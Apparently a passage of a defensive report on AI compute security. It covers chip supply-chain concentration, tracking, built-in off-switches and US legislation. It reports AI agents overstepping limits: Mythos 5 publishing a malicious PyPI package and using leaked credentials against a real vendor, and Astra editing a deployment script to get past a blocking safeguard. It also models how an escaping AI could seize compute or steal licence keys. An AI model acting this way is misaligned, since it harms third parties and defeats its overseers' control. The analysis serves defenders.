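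Astra often asked the user for permission, but it sometimes went ahead after only automated messages, even when it had recognised them as automated. It also often considered, correctly, that its surroundings might be simulated, so these results, like the October ones, leave doubt about how it would treat real projects. The Institute was still studying this when OpenAI published the card.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 model reached real machines while trying to capture a flag in a hacking exercise. It had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) first described the case on 30 July, and a longer assessment followed.

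According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, setup instructions in the exercise mentioned a Python package that did not exist. Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site where programmers get most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and the email service required a phone number. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy a number. When that failed, it found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

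The package was public for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs new packages to test them for malware. Mythos 5 used credentials that leaked from one of the 15 systems to get into a real security vendor's database.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the internet as a simulation, but it withdrew that interpretation in its later assessment. Clearer signs that the environment was real hardly changed the model's actions, as in the Institute's experiments with Mythos 5, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to similarly biased reasoning and to recklessness about possible harm.

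Anthropic also recreated the exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did it only after stating, again correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents of this severity. All four happened in hacking exercises without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise.

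These agents were trying to finish a task, as Hugging Face's attackers were, and none of them used the access to run copies of itself. But the PyPI case shows that an AI can publish malicious software that strangers' machines will install, without a stolen signing key or human help. Hardware vendors' updates are harder to fake because a customer's machine should reject any update without the right signature.

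An AI that works for the vendor might not need to imitate anything. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with Astra and simulated the results of Astra's actions. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of the tasks for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, less than half as many as for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one flagged task, the user had asked for an emergency change to go live from an unreviewed branch, a separate copy of the code. A safeguard blocked the deployment, so Astra edited the deployment script to allow an exception and tried again.

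Astra was trying to do what its user had asked, and the change itself may have been harmless. A similar edit at a company that makes server firmware could send unreviewed code to every customer under a valid signature. The company could prevent this by keeping the release rules and the signing key on a system that its coding agents cannot change, and by requiring a person to approve each release.

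## Where concentration helps the defence and where it hurts

A company that signs firmware for millions of servers gives defenders one system to guard, but an intruder who gets into that system could reach all of them. Chip factories and cloud companies present the same problem. Whether defenders are better off with few suppliers or many depends mainly on how much the attacker needs.

Imagine that one provider holds all the world's compute and has a 95% chance of resisting an attack. Then imagine that 20 equal providers share the same compute, each with the same 95% chance, and that what happens to one has no effect on the others. The expected loss is 5% of the compute in both cases. But the chance that at least one of the 20 providers falls is

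1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

and the chance that all of them fall is 0.05²⁰, or about one in 10²⁶. With a single provider, both chances are 5%.

An AI that needs only a foothold can use any provider's machines, so it would much rather face 20 providers than one. An AI that wants to control or disable most of the world's compute would prefer a single provider, because its chance of capturing even half the compute from 20 providers would be about one in 90 million.

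### Unequal providers and shared parts

Real providers differ in how secure they are. A large company can afford a bigger security team, which strengthens the case for concentration as a way to deny an attacker a foothold. If a single provider resists 95% of attacks, each of 20 providers would have to resist 99.74% to keep the attacker's chance of a foothold the same. Small companies are unlikely to be that much better than large ones, and SemiAnalysis's tests of neoclouds suggest that many are worse.

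An AI can also choose which provider to attack. If each of the 323 providers that SemiAnalysis tracks independently had a 95% chance of resisting, the chance that all of them would resist would be about one in 16 million.

A single provider is also more likely to notice repeated attempts. Ten attempts would give the AI a 40% chance of getting in, but the provider's staff would see every failure and might recognise the pattern. Ten companies that each see one failed attempt could miss the pattern unless they share their records.

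The model's weakest assumption is that providers fall independently. Many of them use the same chips, drivers and management software, so a single flaw can break many of their systems at once, which is called a common-mode failure. Suppose each of the 20 providers still has a 5% chance of falling, but there is a 1% chance of a flaw in shared software that brings them all down together.

| Arrangement | Expected loss | At least one provider falls | All the compute falls |
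|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 20 independent providers | 5% | 64% | about 1 in 10²⁶ |
| 20 providers with shared software | 5% | 57% | 1% |

The shared software barely changes the AI's chance of a foothold, but it raises the chance of a total loss from almost zero to 1%. An industry with many companies and one software supplier can therefore have both many weak providers and a single flaw that affects them all.

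### Counting new chips

Concentration helps defenders most in manufacturing, because it makes new accelerators possible to count. Sastry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or trained models. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. Owners can lock chips away, and officials can count them and measure their speed. Because so few companies design and make chips, governments could find out who is building advanced AI and influence who gets the hardware.

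*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI chip supply chain with that of nuclear equipment. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Belfield proposes giving every advanced chip a unique identity in a register, recording each change of owner, and sending auditors to check random samples.

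The memory makers could provide a separate check on the register. Each Nvidia Blackwell accelerator uses eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so if the three HBM makers reported shipping 8 million stacks for Blackwell, there should be about 1 million accelerators. If the register listed only 990,000, Nvidia or its packaging company would have to explain what happened to the other 80,000 stacks. The explanation might be innocent, since a 1% failure rate in packaging would account for the whole gap. This check could therefore reveal the loss of a large shipment, but not the loss of 64 accelerators.

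Random audits have a similar limit. If 64 chips were missing from a site with 1,000, an auditor who tried to find 50 chips chosen at random from the 1,000 would have about a 96% chance of noticing. If the same number were missing from a site with 100,000, the auditor would have to look for about 4,600 to have a 95% chance. The auditor would also have to read each chip's identity from the chip itself, because the defendants in the Supermicro case allegedly fooled inspectors with dummy servers and transferred stickers.

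Barnett calls the concentrated supply chain "a governance asset" and wants governments to preserve it by restricting exports of chipmaking equipment. Barnett also wants them to limit direct sales of accelerators to small buyers, who could rent from large data centres instead. In the model, limiting these sales would leave an AI fewer weak points of entry, but a successful attack on one of the remaining providers would capture more accelerators.

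Keeping most accelerators in a few known places would also make them easier to switch off. Barnett cites a RAND report on what governments might do if a catastrophically dangerous AI were already copying itself across the world's computers. The options include shutting down the global internet and setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics on the ground. Even these might fail, partly because some data centres have shielding against such pulses. If the AI had not spread beyond a few dozen large sites, disconnecting them would do far less damage.

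### Chips that have already left the factory

A register of new chips would not cover those already sold, which Barnett considers much harder to track than new production. Smuggled accelerators may leave no financial records. Governments might build secret stockpiles if they expected restrictions, and they might refuse to let inspectors into military data centres. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so Barnett recommends acting early.

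Under the international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025, a coalition led by the United States and China would both track new accelerators from the factory and search for existing ones. The search would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, intelligence, data on electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Owners would have to move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have constant physical access.

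Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They designed the agreement to stop companies from training superintelligent AI, which takes thousands of chips, so the limit of 16 suits that purpose. The limit would be less effective against an escaped AI, because a 1-terabyte model could run on the largest group of chips the agreement would leave unmonitored.

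Existing chips would be a problem for a long time. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had diverted 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, enough for about 10,000 footholds of 64 each. Most are probably in use by people who paid a lot for them, so an AI could not easily take them over. But owners of smuggled chips would have a reason not to report a break-in to the police.

Barnett and Scher both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, so their proposals don't independently support each other. Researchers who accept the same facts about compute can be more cautious about acting on them. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, which summarises the 2024 paper, calls control over compute "a double-edged sword" that governments could also use to restrict civil liberties or entrench authoritarian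 rule.

### One flaw in everyone's software

A clear recent example of a shared weakness in AI data centres is CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit. Cloud companies often run customers' programs in isolated containers, and the toolkit lets those programs use the server's GPUs. The security company Wiz disclosed in July 2025 that a malicious container could use the flaw to break out and take control of the server. The flaw scored 9.0 out of 10 for severity, and Wiz found vulnerable copies of the toolkit in 37% of the cloud environments in its data.

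An AI that rented part of one shared server could have used such a flaw to break out of its container and reach the other customers' programs and GPUs. It could then have repeated the method at any other provider that had not yet installed Nvidia's fix.

But Wiz's 37% is the share of environments that had the vulnerable software, and an intruder could not have taken over all of them at once, because they would have had to get a malicious container onto each server. Many cloud companies also put every customer in a separate virtual machine, which is a stronger barrier than a container. An intruder who broke out of a container there would have gained control only of a virtual machine they were already renting.

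Google trains its models on its own TPUs and Amazon also designs accelerators, so Longterm Wiki's *Concentrated Compute as a Cybersecurity Risk* exaggerates when it treats flaws like this as evidence that the industry has no diversity of hardware to fall back on. The page also raises the better question of whether more kinds of chip would help if the programs that run on them still shared the Linux operating system and PyTorch, the most widely used software for building AI models. A company with two kinds of accelerator would be less likely to lose everything to one flaw, but it would have two sets of drivers and firmware to keep secure, which could make it easier for an attacker to get in.

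### Two outages that nobody intended

Accidents give a better idea of how far a single fault can spread. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers. The program that received it runs deep in the operating system, so the fault crashed the whole computer, often again at each restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had crashed about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world.

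The machines disabled by CrowdStrike's faulty update were less than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to large organisations that other people depend on. Withdrawing the update did not repair them. Staff often had to go to each computer, start it in a special mode and delete a file. CrowdStrike needed about ten days to get nearly all of its customers' machines back online.

A similar fault in an Nvidia driver would probably spread more slowly, because AI companies usually choose when to install a new driver and try it on a few servers first. CrowdStrike's customers had no way to delay the type of update that contained the fault. CrowdStrike has since begun sending such updates out in stages and giving customers more control over them. With staged updates, though, most machines also get fixes for flaws like the one in Nvidia's toolkit later, and attackers can study a fix to learn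 what it repairs. A company could reasonably install urgent security fixes within a day and let everything else wait.

The October 2025 failure at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, started inside that one provider. According to Amazon, the cause was an automated system that maintains the internet addresses of a database service in Northern Virginia. Two copies of the system were running at the same time. One applied an old plan for the addresses, and the other then deleted that plan as out of date, which left the database with no address. Programs and other AWS services that relied on the database, including the service that starts new servers, could no longer find it.

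AWS restored the database in under three hours but took about fourteen and a half hours to return everything to normal. Ookla, which runs a site where people report outages, counted more than 17 million reports. Most of AWS's other regions stayed up, which limited the damage.

Servers that were already running when the AWS outage began generally kept running. An AI with access to them would have lost little, while anyone who needed new servers to investigate it would have had to wait or use another region. Outages can therefore hurt defenders more than an intruder, even though they give the intruder no extra compute. A company that monitors its AI agents should run some of that monitoring on another provider's machines, so that one fault can't disable all of it.

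None of these cases was an attack. The CrowdStrike and AWS outages show how much one mistake can stop. The Nvidia flaw suggests that one method of entry might work in many places, which is much more useful than an outage to an AI trying to get compute.

### Off-switches inside the chip

Some researchers want to build controls into accelerators so that someone who stole a chip could not use it without permission. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits called security blocks in each chip. Each block stops an essential operation, such as addition or data routing, unless the chip has recently received permission to run.

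Permission works as follows:

1. The block generates a random 128-bit number and sends it to an authoriser, which might be a regulator or a group of countries.
2. The authoriser signs a licence for that number with a secret key and sends it back.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key that is part of its circuit. If the licence is valid, the block adds to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. When it reaches zero, the block stops working.

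The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on. A thief can't copy the secret key from the chip, because the chip doesn't contain it, and can't reuse an old licence, because the block requires a new number each time. A stolen chip stops when the licences stop, even in a shielded room with no internet connection, because it doesn't need an order to turn off.

The large number of blocks is meant to reverse the usual advantage of attackers. An intruder normally needs to find one weak point, but here the thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Even 10,000 blocks would take up only about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100:

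40,000 × 10,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.005

Petrie mainly wants to prevent a group with a budget of around $1 billion from using at least 10,000 chips without authorisation. The blocks would also have to be designed into new chips, so they would not affect accelerators already in use. Petrie has suggested a version that uses the security hardware in existing chips and would be quicker to introduce, but a skilled attacker with physical access might get around it.

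*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related but broader device called FlexHEG. It would seal the accelerator in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that has access to all the data and instructions going in and out. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also be set to destroy the accelerator.

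The second processor could enforce rules about what the accelerator may do. The owner might set those rules, or a group of countries might have to agree on them. For example, the processor could encrypt a model's weights before they leave the device, so that only approved devices could decrypt them. An AI that tried to escape by copying its encrypted weights to a captured neocloud could not run them there.

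Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and to support simpler rules. The device's case would have to withstand tampering by governments with specialised laboratories, and all sides would have to trust the factories that made it. They also concede that the devices could govern only the most advanced AI, not models small enough to run on ordinary hardware.

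### Keys worth stealing

These controls would help most when defenders knew which chips an AI had taken. If it seized a whole neocloud, the authoriser could refuse to renew that company's licences, and the accelerators would stop within days. But if it secretly took over eight servers, their owner would keep renewing the licences without knowing that the AI was using the chips.

The controls would also create new targets. Petrie names two attacks on the authoriser. A thief with a copy of the secret key could sign unlimited licences and make every diverted chip usable again. Someone who destroyed all copies of the key would permanently disable every chip that depended on it.

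An AI could stop installed accelerators that need a licence key to run within days by destroying the key, whereas stopping a factory would leave them running. If the AI itself ran on older accelerators without off-switches, it would keep its own compute while its rivals lost theirs.

Petrie's main answer is to divide the key among several independent parties, a minimum number of whom must cooperate to sign a licence. Suppose there are five key holders, and an attacker has a 5% chance of stealing any one holder's share and a separate 5% chance of destroying it. The right minimum depends on which attack is worse:

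| Holders needed to sign | Chance that an attacker can sign | Chance that nobody can sign any more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring three of the five keeps both risks low. But the calculation assumes the holders fail independently, as the 20 providers did. If all five kept their shares in the same model of security device, one flaw in that model could expose every share. Petrie also recommends backups in different places and a different key for each batch of chips, so that losing one key would not affect every batch.

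The licence service would have to be very reliable. Petrie's example has a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and each block needs two licences a day. That is 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. An outage as long as the one at AWS would stop the chips if their licences lasted only twelve hours. Petrie suggests making licences valid for several days, and delivering them by satellite or even on physical storage devices in an emergency. But longer licences would also give an AI on stolen chips more time before the chips stopped.

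Supply-chain tampering is another weak point, because a hidden change to the circuit could make the security blocks accept false licences. Petrie would look for such changes by taking apart a sample of finished chips and photographing them. This inspection would work better if the security blocks did not contain the look-alike cells that Dorschel and colleagues found.

Petrie and colleagues suggest that FlexHEG devices might have to install new firmware about every three months or stop working. This would keep old flaws from lasting for years, but it would also give attackers a route to every device, like the one used in the SolarWinds attack. They want anyone to be able to inspect the design, and they keep the mechanism that destroys a chip separate from the second processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

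### What Nvidia objects to

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued against such controls in an August 2025 post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that hackers and hostile governments would look for any hidden way to disable a chip, and that customers would stop trusting American hardware. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in one of its chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

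Reber's example was the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones that the US government promoted in 1993. It was built to let officials listen in if they obtained the keys. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that users could bypass this feature and keep the encryption. Few people bought the chip, and the government dropped it. The case supports both of Reber's points, since the control was flawed and customers did not want it.

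Supporters can reply that Petrie's design is not a secret backdoor, because anyone could study it and the block contains only a public key. They can also point out that Nvidia already holds the keys that sign its firmware, so someone who stole them might be able to attack its customers' accelerators even without an off-switch.

But an owner can refuse a firmware update, test it first or restore an old version. A chip that needs regular licences stops working if they don't arrive, whatever its owner does. Nvidia's objection is therefore strong against off-switches that depend on a single key, and weaker if several independent parties hold the key. It is weaker still against a device that only reports where a chip is.

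### Checking where a chip is

A location check can measure how long a chip takes to reply. A trusted server sends the chip a random message, and the chip signs its reply with its own key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 400 kilometres, so the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. Someone could make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, but could not make it seem nearer without copying its key.

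Delays in network equipment make the location estimate less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would be enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not a buyer's data centre from a warehouse across town.

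Nvidia now uses location checks itself. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Voltgrid News adds that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement and that the tool covers over 100,000 GPUs. That number is around 2% of the accelerators Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone.

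Nvidia can set such a rule because neoclouds have few other places to buy. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) describes a report that Nvidia also demands lists of their customers and what each one needs before it allocates any GPUs, and that it can take chips back if a data centre is late. The lists might include customers too small for the new American rule on remote access, which applies above 12 million points of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. They could help Nvidia notice when the same false company is a customer of several neoclouds. An intruder in Nvidia's network would also learn from them who has accelerators and where.

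Location checks, like export controls, would do little against an AI that rented or bought servers inside the United States, because the chips would be where their owner said they were.

### Legislation in the United States

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks or something similar for exported advanced chips. The text in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) argues that better tracking would let the government relax other export controls and approve larger shipments to friendly countries. *Action Alert* (2026), from FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, urged the House Foreign Affairs Committee to approve it as a national security measure. The committee approved it on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip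 Security Act*, 2025).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him in private technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Nvidia announced its own tracking requirement two weeks later, which makes it harder to argue that tracking is infeasible.

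The bill would allow facility inspections or company statements as well as signals from the chip, so it might not lead to any new hardware. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government about $12 million between 2026 and 2031, less than the price of 400 H100s. Inspecting every large buyer would surely cost more, so the estimate suggests a modest programme.

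On 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill and two others to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) describes the other two in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to such chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment and require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing certain machines in China.

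Congress had not yet voted on the combined bill. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an AI safety advocacy group estimates a chance as high as 65% that at least a couple of these measures will pass.

The MATCH Act comes closest to following Barnett's advice to keep the supply chain concentrated, although its supporters are concerned about China, not a misaligned AI. No off-switch appears in the descriptions of these bills, so the bills would create no licence key for an AI to steal.

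### A verdict for each stage

Defenders can get some of the benefits of concentration without all of the risk. Chips are easier to count when few companies make them, but whether production survives an accident or attack depends on having several sites that don't fail together. One company with factories in several countries can meet both needs, but only if malware can't spread between the factories through a shared network, as it did at TSMC in 2018.

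Cloud computing is similar. A large provider can divide its data centres into regions that share as little as possible, so an intruder in one cannot easily reach the rest. Small providers can't do this cheaply, but they can share warnings and install fixes quickly.

The table applies this to each stage. "Using running machines" includes renting them under a false name.

| Stage | Suppliers | Aim it exposes | Does concentration help defenders? | Defence that follows |
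|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software | 3 | Tampering | No. One altered program could affect many companies' chips | Check designs with another company's software |
| Accelerator design | Nvidia and a few rivals | Tampering, obtaining new chips | Both. Nvidia can register most new chips, but an intruder there could affect most of them | Register every chip, and require several people to approve signed releases |
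| Lithography machines | 1 for the finest patterns | Denial | Mostly yes. Nobody can secretly equip an advanced factory, and installed machines keep working for a time if deliveries stop | Control sales, and store spare parts near the factories |
| Chip manufacture and packaging | 1 main company | Denial, tampering | Both. It makes chips countable, but a long stoppage would affect nearly everyone | Separate the factories' networks, protect design files, and spread production over several sites |
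| High-bandwidth memory | 3 | Denial | Mostly yes. Shipments provide a check on the number of accelerators, and two suppliers would remain if one stopped | Compare memory shipments with the chip register |
| Server assembly and resale | Many | Obtaining new chips | There is too little concentration to help much | Follow each chip to its final site, and read its identity electronically |
| Firmware, drivers and GPU software | A few | Tampering, using running machines | No. One flaw or false update can reach many providers | Install ordinary updates in stages and urgent fixes quickly |
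| Hyperscalers | 5, with 71% of compute | Using running machines, denial | Yes against a foothold, no against an attack on the whole system | Keep regions separate, and run monitoring on another provider's machines |
| Neoclouds | Hundreds | Using running machines | There is too little concentration to help. An AI can look for the weakest | Set minimum security standards, and share warnings about intruders and false customers |
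| Keys for built-in chip controls, if governments adopt them | 1 authoriser or a small group | Denial, obtaining new chips | Both. Defenders could stop stolen chips, but so much would depend on the keys that an AI might want to steal or destroy them | Divide each key among independent holders, and use different keys for different batches |
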